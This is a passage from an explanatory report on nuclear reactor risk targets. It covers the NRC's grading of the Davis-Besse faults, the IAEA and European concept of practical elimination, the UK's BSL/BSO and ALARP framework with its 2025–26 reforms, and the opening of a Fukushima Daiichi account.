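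To calculate the increase in CDF, analysts had to estimate how fast the cavity was growing and when the lining would burst. FirstEnergy suggested an average of 2 inches a year, with an upper bound of 4 inches near the end. NRC staff knew too little to choose a most likely value, so they used an upper bound of 7 inches, based on two EPRI experiments under similar conditions. FirstEnergy objected that such rapid corrosion would not have lasted long, but it did not contest the grade. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a Red Finding* (2003), issued on 29 May, put the increase from the cavity above 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

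By then the reactor had been shut down for more than a year, and it did not restart until 2004. The colour could guide the NRC's response, but it came too late to help inspectors find the problem. The agency concentrates inspections on equipment it considers important to risk, so risks missing from the PRA can also receive too little inspection. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the event was preventable. Tests had already shown that leaking boric acid could corrode steel at about 4 inches a year, but few NRC staff knew the results. The task force wanted the agency to examine how it assesses risks from passive components such as reactor vessels. GAO reported that by 2004 the NRC had postponed that work indefinitely because of limited resources.

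### Three faults with three separate colours

During the shutdown, FirstEnergy found two more faults. After a large leak, emergency pumps draw water from a sump at the bottom of the containment and return it to the core. Loose paint and insulation could have clogged the sump's screen, and smaller debris could have damaged the high-pressure pumps. The NRC graded the sump finding Yellow and the pump finding White.

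The NRC graded each fault as if the others did not exist. Its *Final Significance Determination for a Yellow Finding* (2003) explains that faults with independent causes receive separate grades because the grading process is meant to direct inspectors to an owner's failings, not to determine the plant's total risk.

The faults were much more dangerous together because the cavity made the plant more likely to need the sump, and the debris made the sump more likely to fail when needed. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) combined all three faults over the year before the discovery. It estimated a 3 percent chance of a large loss-of-coolant accident that year, a 20 percent chance that the sump would clog in such an accident, and an 80 percent chance that cooling would fail if it did. This sequence alone gives 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4.8 × 10⁻³. With smaller breaks and other sequences, the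 added probability of core damage was about 6 × 10⁻³, or 1 in 170, which is 60 times the Red boundary.

This figure is very uncertain because it relied on expert judgment about the cavity. Different assumptions about the sump gave results ranging from a few in 1,000 to several in 100. Even the lower results are far above those implied by the separate colours.

### How close real events came to core damage

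The 2005 analysis was part of the accident sequence precursor programme, in which NRC researchers estimate how close events at American plants came to core damage. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. If equipment was broken but no accident sequence began, researchers calculate how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. If a sequence began, they take the initiating event as given and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would fail. At the invented plant, a loss of grid power would score 0.01 × 0.04 = 4 × 10⁻⁴, even if every generator started.

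An event normally counts as a precursor if its result is at least 10⁻⁶, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 10⁻³. If inspectors have already graded a fault, the researchers usually adopt that result. They do their own analysis if several faults overlapped or if the owner did nothing wrong.

Hunter counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two losses of grid power accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. Diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the record for a three-year period.

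Precursors provide a partial check on the core damage benchmark before an accident occurs. At 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents in a fleet of 100 reactors is 0.01 a year. By the 2005 estimate, Davis-Besse alone accounted for 0.006 expected accidents in one year, although its estimated CDF had been below the benchmark. But this check is not fully independent, because the researchers also use PRA models, and their calculations include a hidden fault only after someone has found it.

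### Disputes over assumptions

The NRC first sends the owner a preliminary colour. The owner can respond in writing or at a conference, and can appeal the final decision within 30 days. If a finding is close to the boundary between two colours, one assumption can change its colour. For example, if the owner of the invented plant shows that operators could have restored the broken pump by hand half the time, the increase over 15 days falls from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the finding becomes White instead of Yellow.

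An owner can also argue that the failure was not its fault. In 2023 a diesel generator failed at Sequoyah, a two-reactor plant in Tennessee, and the NRC issued a preliminary finding above Green. After reviewing the owner's evaluation, the agency decided there was no performance deficiency and recorded only a minor maintenance violation, which it could not directly link to the failure. The precursor researchers still calculated added core damage probabilities of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other, which would correspond to Yellow and White. Counting only findings above Green therefore understates how often equipment failures create risk. Only about half of the precursors from 2015 to 2024 came from such findings.

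### The changes approved in March 2026

On 25 March 2026 the Commission approved revisions to the Reactor Oversight Process. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) calls them the most substantial since the process began. The staff's plan cut yearly baseline inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38 percent, from 2,018 hours to 1,245. Executive Order 14300 had directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens, and a 2024 law had called for more efficient inspections.

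King justified the cuts by citing the industry's improvement since 2000. Annual precursors had fallen by about 60 percent, and automatic or emergency shutdowns by about half. From 2015, the NRC issued an average of about 70 percent fewer findings above Green a year than in the preceding 15 years, partly because it had revised its security thresholds. However, most of the decline in precursors seems to have come before 2015, since Hunter found no significant trend in their overall rate over the following decade.

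The staff acknowledged that cutting inspections could leave problems hidden or delay the discovery of declining safety. One cut reduces the time spent reviewing boric acid corrosion, which caused the cavity at Davis-Besse. The staff also wanted to end the regular team inspections of how owners find and correct their own problems. The Commission kept these inspections but made them smaller and scheduled them every three years instead of every two (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

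The Commission also raised the threshold for recording a fault as a finding. At Davis-Besse, inspectors classed the corrosion as more than minor because it would become more serious if left uncorrected. Under the new criteria, a fault generally needs to have had an actual effect, such as making a safety system inoperable. A reduced safety margin counts as minor if the equipment can still do its job. Owners must still correct minor violations. The criteria took effect on 18 May 2026 and did not change the grading of findings above Green.

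Under the new screening, a cavity in a reactor head would still qualify as a finding, but boric acid deposits from an unknown source might not. At Davis-Besse, such deposits were among the few visible signs of the leak. One staff member formally disagreed with the new screening, but the NRC did not publish the objection.

The NRC (2026) expects fewer Green findings as a result. Their number will be a poor measure of whether the changes worked, because it would fall even if plants were no safer. The staff plan to review the changes by December 2028. Shutdowns and precursors will be more useful evidence, since they do not depend on the new threshold.

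## International targets and the practical elimination of large releases

The NRC's safety goals applied only to American plants, but the Chernobyl accident in 1986 spread contamination across much of Europe. Afterwards the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), published safety principles for all countries in 1988 as INSAG-3 and revised them in 1999 as INSAG-12. Both reports contain numerical targets for accidents. The revision adds a non-numerical objective for designers of new plants, the "practical elimination" of large early releases. European regulators have since made practical elimination central to their requirements for new reactors.

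### The INSAG targets

For existing plants, INSAG set a target of less than about one case of severe core damage in 10,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁴ per reactor-year), the figure that the NRC's advisory committee had proposed in 1980. Its goal for future plants was ten times stricter, 10⁻⁵. INSAG also thought that good management of a severe accident could make large releases at least ten times rarer than core damage, which implies a frequency below 10⁻⁵ at existing plants. The NRC's committee suggested the same ratio in 1987. The NRC tried but failed to define a "large" release. INSAG defined it as one that requires a short-term response outside the plant, such as an evacuation.

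The IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-12, 1999) explains these figures. INSAG held that nuclear plants should pose no more risk than competing energy sources, and it wanted quantitative goals because such comparisons depend on calculated risks. But it did not derive 10⁻⁴ from the comparison. The stricter goal for future plants reflects what INSAG thought designers could achieve if they considered severe accidents and multiple failures from the start.

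The target for existing plants was more demanding than the historical record. By 1988 the world's reactors had accumulated about 4,600 reactor-years of operation. At a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, about half an accident with severe core damage would be expected in that time, but at least two had occurred, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. INSAG argued that the causes were specific to those plants and that later improvements had made such accidents less likely.

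The targets were not binding. The IAEA did not ask its member states to comment on the draft, and its Board of Governors never adopted the report as a safety standard.

### Core melts that a containment cannot withstand

IRSN (2020), then the French regulator's technical adviser, traces the term "practical elimination" to 1993 in *The "practical elimination" approach of accident situations for water-cooled nuclear power reactors*. At that time, France and Germany were planning a new pressurised-water reactor, which became the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), and wanted its containment to hold even if the core melted. This seemed feasible for most core melts, because pressure and temperature in the building rise slowly enough for cooling systems to work. But a hydrogen detonation could burst the building almost at once, and no one could show that a realistic design would survive every such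 event.

The designer therefore had to prevent these accidents altogether. Strictly speaking, an accident is eliminated only if it is physically impossible. Designers can seldom prove that, so the regulators added the word "practically".

The IAEA's 2024 guide *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (SSG-88) defines a sequence as practically eliminated if it is shown to be physically impossible or, "with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely to arise". The designer must show this for sequences that could cause an early or a large release and that no reasonably practicable measure could mitigate. A release is early if people outside the plant need protection but probably cannot get it in time. It is large if protective measures limited in time and area would not be enough. The IAEA does not define either term in becquerels, although Finland, Japan and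 some other countries have set their own limits for caesium-137.

The guide sorts the sequences into five groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Sudden core damage that also breaks the containment | The reactor vessel ruptures |
| Early containment failure after a melt | Hydrogen explodes |
| Late containment failure after a melt | The molten core eats through the concrete floor |
| Containment bypass | A steam generator tube breaks and opens a path out of the building |
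| Severe damage to spent fuel | A storage pool loses its water |

Regulators disagree about whether practical elimination should cover late failures. IRSN would exclude them because operators have time to act and designers can add equipment to limit the release. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) reports in its summary of *Practical Elimination Applied to New NPP designs* that all its members apply the concept to early failures but only some apply it to late ones.

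### How a designer makes the case

Designers first list the accident sequences, working down from the phenomena that could break the containment and up from each fault that could melt the core. The list has to include sequences during shutdowns, when the containment may be open and workers may not be able to close it in time.

Designers try to show that each accident sequence that could cause a large release is physically impossible. WENRA's simplest example, in *Safety of new NPP designs* (2013), is a crane that can lift a load only five metres and so can never drop it from ten. A more typical case is a slug of cooling water without boron, which could set off a violent surge of power in the core. The surge cannot happen if the tanks connected to the reactor are too small to hold a dangerous amount of this water. The argument must not depend on a pump, a moving valve or an operator, since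 any of these can fail.

Few sequences can be ruled out this way. For the others, the designer has to show that the lines of defence are sufficient and independent, and that each would work under accident conditions. Earthquakes, floods and earlier maintenance errors must not disable them. Where the physics is poorly understood, analysts vary their assumptions to see whether the conclusion still holds.

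No safety system could cope with a rupture of the reactor vessel, so the designer has to argue that the vessel will not break, based on its material, the quality of its manufacture, its tolerance of small cracks and regular inspection. Analysts can supplement this argument by calculating how likely a crack is to grow and cause a rupture. The cavity at Davis-Besse grew for years before anyone found it, which shows how much such an argument depends on inspection.

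Manufacturing can also go wrong. In 2015 the French regulator disclosed that parts of the top and bottom of the vessel at Flamanville 3, France's first EPR, contained too much carbon, which makes steel less tough. The regulator accepted the vessel in 2017 after further tests, but required extra inspections of the bottom. It limited how long the owner could use the top because it was not satisfied that such inspections were feasible there.

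### Why a low frequency is not enough

Suppose a designer calculates a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. Even if every core melt caused a large release, the frequency of large releases would be a tenth of a 10⁻⁶ limit. The designer might conclude that the containment needs no protection against a melt.

The IAEA and WENRA both reject this reasoning. The IAEA expects designers to assume that the core can melt and to protect the containment accordingly. Under WENRA's position, designers must still add any reasonably practicable measure that lowers the risk further, however low the calculated frequency. French and German experts had ruled out a general probabilistic "cut-off" in their 2000 guidelines, which IRSN quotes.

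One reason is that estimates of very low frequencies depend heavily on the model. The control-rod estimate in the *Reactor Safety Study* showed that allowing for a shared cause of failure can raise a calculated probability a millionfold. A plant designed around the lower figure would have little protection if the higher one were correct.

A separate cut-off for each sequence would also allow the total to exceed an overall limit. Twenty sequences at 10⁻⁷ each add up to 2 × 10⁻⁶, twice a limit of 10⁻⁶, although each is well below it. Under the IAEA guide, designers who use probabilistic arguments should therefore compare the sum with any target that applies.

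### The European Pressurised Reactor

If a core melts while the reactor is still at high pressure, the vessel can fail and spray molten material into the containment. The hot droplets heat the air and react chemically, which may raise the pressure enough to break the building. The EPR has dedicated valves that release the reactor's pressure first, so that the melt flows out of the vessel instead of spraying. At Flamanville 3, the operators have to open these valves by hand, so the designer cannot claim that a high-pressure melt is physically impossible. IRSN accepts such an action as part of the case for practical elimination only if the operators have clear information and enough time.

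As an invented example, suppose accidents that could lead to a high-pressure melt have a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, the operators fail to act 1 time in 100, and the valves fail 1 time in 1,000. The frequency of a high-pressure melt is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year. If one in ten of these accidents also cuts the power to the valves, the frequency rises tenfold, to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Separate power supplies for the valves would therefore reduce the frequency more here than a more reliable valve would.

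Once the pressure is low, the molten core eventually falls through the bottom of the vessel. It collects in a pit and then spreads over a large floor, the core catcher, where water cools it. Both areas are dry when the melt arrives, which reduces the risk of a steam explosion. Recombiners, devices that need no power, turn hydrogen back into water before it can reach an explosive concentration. The spent fuel pool is outside the containment, so the designer has to practically eliminate fuel melting there.

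A cost-benefit test might not have required these features. According to EDF Energy, Areva, the EPR's developer, assessed further changes to the design for its American licence application and found none worth their cost. This is unsurprising for a plant with a low calculated risk. With a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year, and the 300,000 person-rem and $10 billion of property damage per accident assumed for the hypothetical upgrade earlier, preventing every accident for 60 years would be worth about $320,000 at a 3 percent discount rate. That is almost certainly far less than the price of a core catcher.

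### From guidelines to European law

The IAEA included practical elimination in its design requirements, SSR-2/1, in 2012 and revised the requirements in 2016. They contain no numerical limit for releases. IAEA standards do not bind member states, but many countries use them in their own regulations.

WENRA proposed its objectives for new reactors in 2009 and adopted them in 2010. Under these objectives, accidents with core melt that would lead to early or large releases "have to be practically eliminated". For all other core melts, the design must ensure that only limited protective measures are necessary. WENRA chose qualitative wording partly so that the public could understand it. It also reported in *Safety Objectives for New Power Reactors* (2009) that participants in earlier international discussions had found it difficult to define sound numerical criteria, and had stressed that meeting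 such criteria should not end the search for improvements.

In 2013 the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) defined "limited" protective measures numerically, using distances instead of frequencies. After a core melt that the design is meant to handle, nobody more than about 3 km from the plant should have to evacuate, and nobody more than about 5 km away should have to shelter. Food grown outside the sheltering zone should generally be safe to eat after the first year, and nobody should have to move away permanently. Designers can check a design against these goals by calculating the consequences of a given release, without estimating how often it occurs. The goals also address disruption and contamination, which the American health objectives do not cover.

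The European Union wrote a similar objective into law in 2014, when it amended the Euratom nuclear safety directive. Article 8a requires member states to aim to avoid both early releases and large releases. WENRA describes the article as based on its own objective for core melts. The directive does not use the term "practical elimination", so countries can choose other ways to demonstrate compliance.

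### Do the objectives bind old plants?

Article 8a applies in full only to plants that received their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. For older plants, it is a reference for the "reasonably practicable" improvements that owners must make in good time. Even Flamanville 3, which France licensed in 2007, counts as an older plant.

After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty on civil reactors, to apply the objective of avoiding long-term contamination to existing plants as well as new ones. The United States and other countries opposed amending the treaty. In February 2015 the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which is not legally binding. Under its first principle, new plants should avoid early releases and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. Under the second, countries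 should regularly assess existing plants against that objective and make reasonably practicable improvements.

Supporters of a single standard for old and new plants argue that people living nearby face the same harm from a release whenever the plant was licensed. Joint Project (2023), a network of European campaign groups, has raised practical elimination in the debate over extending the lives of old reactors. The arguments against a single standard are mostly about engineering. The IAEA notes that owners may be unable to fit an old plant with the same equipment for holding a molten core as a new one, or to make its safety systems as independent. A strict rule could therefore force some plants to close.

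The compromise makes the standard for an old plant depend on what "reasonably practicable" means. Under the demanding test WENRA describes, an owner must make an improvement unless the effort would be "grossly disproportionate" to the safety benefit. The American backfit rule normally requires the benefit to justify the cost. An upgrade that costs somewhat more than its calculated benefit could therefore be compulsory in Europe but not in the United States.

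### A criterion without a number

A regulator who accepts one design and rejects another needs some threshold for "extremely unlikely". If the threshold is a frequency, the regulator could publish it, and others could dispute it as they dispute 10⁻⁴. If there is no threshold, the result depends on who makes the judgement. The guidelines of 2000 call practical elimination "a matter of judgement", and in IRSN's account it depends on the safety authority's agreement.

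Opponents of publishing a cut-off frequency argue that it would not make a claim of practical elimination easier to verify, because operating experience is far too short to confirm such low figures. An inspector can, however, check whether two valves share a power supply or whether a weld is accessible for testing. A cut-off could also encourage designers to refine the calculation until the result met it, instead of improving the plant.

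This is a good argument against relying on a number alone, but it does not justify having no number. A regulator could require both a low total frequency and a convincing engineering case, as the IAEA guide allows where a country has set a target. Without a numerical target, two regulators could study the same evidence and reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule. IRSN treats every agreement as temporary because it reflects what engineers knew and could build at the time. This is a partial safeguard, since regulators can reopen the question at a plant's periodic safety reviews.

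## The United Kingdom's limits and objectives

British regulators set two values for each risk target. A new plant should at least meet the upper value, and inspectors stop asking for improvements once a plant's risk is below the lower one. Between the two, the owner has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

### The duty behind the numbers

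The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer in Great Britain to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually describe this duty as keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An owner may refuse a safety improvement only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This test is stricter than the American one for backfits and comes from a 1949 court ruling on a death in a coal mine.

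The Act contains no numerical limit, so it cannot be used to determine how much risk is too much. Sir Frank Layfield ran into this problem when he chaired the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor planned for the Suffolk coast. In 1986 he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear plants, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE (1988) did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, which it revised in 1992. Layfield had also wanted the evaluation of risk to be based on public opinion. By July 1988, 24 organisations and individuals had commented on the draft, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament's proceedings.

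HSE's framework has three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A risk in the bottom region is "broadly acceptable". A risk in the middle region is tolerable if the owner has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The upper limit of the tolerable region is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The lower limit is 1 in a million for both.

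The limit for the public came from a comparison with everyday risks. The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reported that HSE equated this limit with the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, and that new nuclear stations had to meet a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE later extended the framework to all workplace risks.

### Two values for every target

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since taken over HSE's nuclear work, turned these regions into targets for its inspectors. Each target has an upper value, the basic safety level (BSL), and a lower value, the basic safety objective (BSO). ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) lists the following targets for accidents that harm people outside the site. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv); 1 mSv is 0.1 rem.

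| Accident target | BSL, per year | BSO, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person, from all accidents at the site | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Dose of 0.1–1 mSv (extra radiation surveys) | 1 | 10⁻² |
| Dose of 1–10 mSv (food restrictions likely) | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ |
| Dose of 10–100 mSv (sheltering or iodine tablets likely) | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Dose of 100–1,000 mSv (evacuation nearby likely) | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
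| Dose above 1,000 mSv | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual, from all accidents at the site | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |

The five dose bands apply to each facility separately. The analyst adds up the frequencies of all accidents in a band, and no single class of accident should account for more than about a tenth of the total. The dose is that received by a hypothetical person who lives close to the plant and stays directly downwind for the whole release. Like Farmer's line of 1967, the bands set lower frequencies for larger accidents, but only in proportion to the dose, so ten times the dose corresponds to a tenth of the frequency.

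### Where the values came from

The values for individual risk are the same as HSE's boundaries for the public. Strictly, those boundaries cover all the radiation a person receives from a plant, including routine releases. Someone who received the legal dose limit of 1 mSv every year would already have a risk of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and adding an accident risk at the BSL would bring the total to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. ONR accepts a total above HSE's boundary because one person is very unlikely to be near both limits.

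The ladder dates from 1992 and is consistent with the individual target. ONR calculates that a facility exactly at every BSL in the ladder would give a person who was always downwind a risk of death of 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Its risk factor of 5 percent per sievert reproduces this figure. In the fourth band, a dose of 1,000 mSv once in 1,000 years gives a risk of 0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The three bands below it each give the same risk, because the dose falls as fast as the frequency rises. ONR treats any dose above 1,000 mSv as fatal, which adds 10⁻⁴ and brings the total to 3 × 10⁻⁴. Allowing for changes in wind and weather reduces the risk to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the BSL for the whole site, which leaves room for the risk from other facilities.

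The target for 100 deaths came from another inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset. The inquiry's Barnes report of 1990 concluded that an accident causing one hundred to several hundred deaths should not happen more than once in 100,000 years. In 1992 HSE expressed this as a limit on the release of two radioactive substances, chosen for the number of cancers they would cause. HSE had trouble with this limit, much as the NRC had with its definition of a large release, because the link between the release and the number of deaths was unclear and the two substances were not the main concern at every site. Research failed to solve either problem, so in 2006 the regulator switched to counting deaths directly. It also considered a target based on how far emergency measures would extend, but could not find adequate technical support for one.

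The count of deaths stops after 100 years and includes only the population of the United Kingdom, so it leaves out deaths from fallout that drifts to France or Ireland. An accident that kills 10,000 people counts the same as one that kills 100. ONR expects most of the deaths to come from very low doses to very large populations, but it also warns analysts not to calculate deaths from trivial individual doses. The dose that analysts treat as trivial could therefore determine whether an accident's estimated death toll reaches 100.

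### A plant between the two values

The invented plant from the first section has a large release frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year and adds 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year to a neighbour's risk of death. Suppose that it is the only plant on a British site and that every large release, and no smaller one, would eventually kill at least 100 people.

The neighbour's risk is a twentieth of the BSO, so an inspector would have little reason to pursue it. The risk of 100 or more deaths is 5 × 10⁻⁶. This is half the BSL but 50 times the BSO, so the plant is tolerable only if the owner has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce this risk.

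The inspector asks about the extra diesel generator from the American example, which would cost $3 million. It would lower the core damage frequency by 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. If one core damage accident in ten leads to a large release, it would also cut the risk of 100 deaths to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. The generator failed the NRC's test because its benefits were worth only $2.3 million at a 7 percent discount rate. To avoid installing it in Britain, the owner would have to argue that paying 1.3 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and that argument is hardly plausible.

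ONR's principles set no fixed ratio, but they require a larger disproportion where the risk is higher. If a factor of 3 were right for this plant, the owner would have to spend up to $6.9 million on an improvement with these benefits. For a plant close to the BSL, the factor might be 10, and the owner would have to spend up to $23 million for the same benefits.

The calculation may not decide the matter, because ONR does not let owners rely on cost-benefit analysis alone or use it to undercut "relevant good practice", meaning the established standards for similar plants. If comparable plants normally have a separate generator of a different make, the owner would need a much stronger argument than a cost-benefit calculation to omit one. Inspectors should also avoid disputes over small refinements to a risk estimate, since moving a number just past a target "does not make an unsafe situation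 safe".

With the new generator, the plant would still be 34 times above the BSO. The owner could lawfully stop there if every further improvement were grossly disproportionate. An owner whose plant is already below the BSO must still make any reasonably practicable improvement, but inspectors will no longer press for it, so compliance depends largely on the owner's conscience.

### Are the levels binding?

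None of the accident targets is legally binding. The only BSLs with legal force are two dose limits for normal operation, 20 mSv a year for radiation workers and 1 mSv a year for the public. Until 2006, BSL stood for "basic safety limit". Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles* records that the regulator then replaced "limit" with "level" and reclassified all the values without legal force as targets.

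Old plants can therefore run above a BSL, but ONR makes this difficult. It assumes that further improvements are very likely to be reasonably practicable and applies a very high factor of disproportion. The owner has to look for new options, through research if necessary, and show that nothing more can reasonably be done in the short term. ONR also wants a plan to reduce the risk as quickly as reasonably practicable, and considers closing the facility or restricting its work. It may accept a short period above a BSL for a good reason, such as emptying an old waste store that would become more dangerous if left alone.

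This policy works only if someone can calculate the risk. The Independent reported that when HSE revised its framework in 1992, HSE could not estimate the risks of the older nuclear stations, so nobody could tell whether those stations met the limit for the public.

### Have the objectives become requirements?

Critics object that the BSO, which was meant to mark where inspectors should stop, has become the standard that designers must reach, and that reaching it is expensive. There is some evidence for the first claim. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, written for the British version of the European Pressurised Reactor, sets the design's risk objectives equal to the BSOs. It cites HSE guidance that meeting them can be an important part of the case that risks are ALARP. In 2014, ONR described the BSOs as benchmarks of "modern safety standards and expectations". A company that wants a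 licence without years of argument has good reason to aim for them.

It is less clear whether this added much to the cost. The European reactor already had features such as the core catcher, which French and German regulators had wanted independently. The comparison with American goals is also mixed. The BSO for individual risk, 10⁻⁶, is somewhat stricter than the NRC's two health objectives, which together allow 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for an average neighbour, while the BSL is 40 times looser than that combined figure. But the BSO for 100 deaths, once in 10 million years, is a tenth of the large release guideline that NRC staff abandoned as too strict. Meeting it could be expensive if designers treat it as compulsory.

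In 2025 the government asked John Fingleton, an economist, to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported in August that the way owners and regulators interpreted "reasonably practicable" encouraged risk aversion and discouraged debate, which affected costs and schedules. Many of the people it had consulted held this view, and most of them presumably stood to gain or lose from its conclusions.

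The final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, made 47 recommendations in November 2025. It argued that the government, rather than individual regulators, should define how much risk is tolerable for the whole country. The law firm Pinsent Masons highlighted a proposal for ministers to issue statutory directions to ONR on what ALARP means. According to World Nuclear News' *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce*, the taskforce believed that clarifying tolerability and proportionality would bring Britain into line with other countries.

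### What has changed since the review

The UK government accepted all the recommendations in principle and published a detailed response on 13 March 2026. It promised an independent panel of experts to review how the nuclear industry applies the tolerability framework. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the panel's deadline is June 2026 and that the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. That definition could matter more than any change to the targets. If the law capped the factor at 2, the owner of the invented plant could refuse to spend more than $4.6 million on improvements worth $2.3 million, however close the plant was to the BSL.

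Work on the definitions has been slow. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

ONR went ahead with its own part and in July published a draft of new assessment principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The draft renames the BSO the "regulatory focus level" and states that nobody should view it as a target or objective. It also renames the targets as a whole "risk indicators", but keeps all the accident values in the table above. The new name for the BSO makes ONR's intention clearer, but designers will still have an incentive to reach that level, because inspectors will still stop seeking improvements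 below it.

The draft would loosen several values for routine doses and for the less severe accidents that designers must plan for. ONR (2026) proposes raising the lower value for routine public doses from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, citing the doses around nuclear sites and how accurately they can be measured. At 5 percent per sievert, 0.02 mSv corresponds to a risk of 1 in a million, which is the boundary of the broadly acceptable region. The proposed value corresponds to 5 in a million, yet the draft leaves the boundary at 1 in a million. ONR has long accepted a similar mismatch for radiation workers because it considered 1 in a million unachievable for them. That argument is weaker for the public, because ONR's 2014 principles cite inquiry evidence that 0.02 mSv was reasonably practicable for new plants on new sites.

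These values may change again. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version. In July, ONR was still awaiting the panel's findings, and it also intends to update the risk framework once it has them.

### The case against loosening

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government's programme rests on assumption instead of evidence. They say the government plays down safety risks and never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They suspect that a less visible motive is to sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines. The comparison with alternatives matters because, under the framework, a risk is tolerable only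 in return for a benefit, and the benefit is smaller if another source could supply the electricity with less risk.

39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by a group of barristers, raises a separate concern that the reforms could reduce regulatory independence. A government that wants new reactors built quickly has an interest in a low factor of disproportion, and statutory directions would let it impose one on the inspectors who assess those reactors.

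The taskforce reasonably answers that engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk a country should accept. Layfield made much the same point in 1986 when he asked for public opinion to guide the evaluation. But he wanted the public to be better informed and to have a say. A panel of experts reporting to ministers achieves neither unless the government publishes the panel's reasoning and invites people to challenge it.

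## Fukushima Daiichi and the hazards that risk assessments left out

By its published figures, the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan was much safer than any of the core damage targets described so far require. In November 2010 its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), reported a core damage frequency (CDF) for Unit 1 of about one accident in 26 million reactor-years, based on a PRA that left out tsunamis. Four months later, the cores of three of the plant's six reactors melted after a tsunami.

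### From earthquake to meltdown

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. At Fukushima Daiichi, units 1, 2 and 3 were running when it struck, and they shut down as designed. The other three units were already shut down for maintenance. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. The tsunami arrived less than an hour later. According to TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, the water stood 4 to 5 metres deep around most of the seaward side of the main buildings.

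The tsunami disabled the seawater pumps that carried away the reactors' heat. It also flooded the lower floors of the turbine buildings, which held batteries, switchgear and several of the generators. Units 1 to 4 lost all alternating current, and in Units 1 and 2 the batteries failed too, so operators could not read most of their instruments.

Each of the three reactors still had a way to cool its core without alternating current, but none worked for long enough. In Unit 1, valves in the cooling system had closed when the batteries failed, but the emergency team believed the system was still running. In Unit 3, operators switched off a steam-driven pump before they had another source of water ready. The reactor then received no water for more than six hours, according to the government Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*. Unit 2's steam-driven pump ran without control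 for nearly three days and then stopped.

Fire engines could pump water into the reactors only when the pressure inside was low. To lower the pressure, workers had to open valves that needed electricity or compressed air, and they had neither. All three cores melted. Hydrogen exploded in three reactor buildings, and the radioactive releases forced well over 100,000 people to leave their homes.

### The frequencies published before 2011

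IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a review by about 180 experts from 42 countries, lists the results that TEPCO had reported in its periodic safety reviews:

| Unit | Year of review | CDF per year | Part due to loss of all alternating current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2010 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 2001 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 2006 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 2008 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

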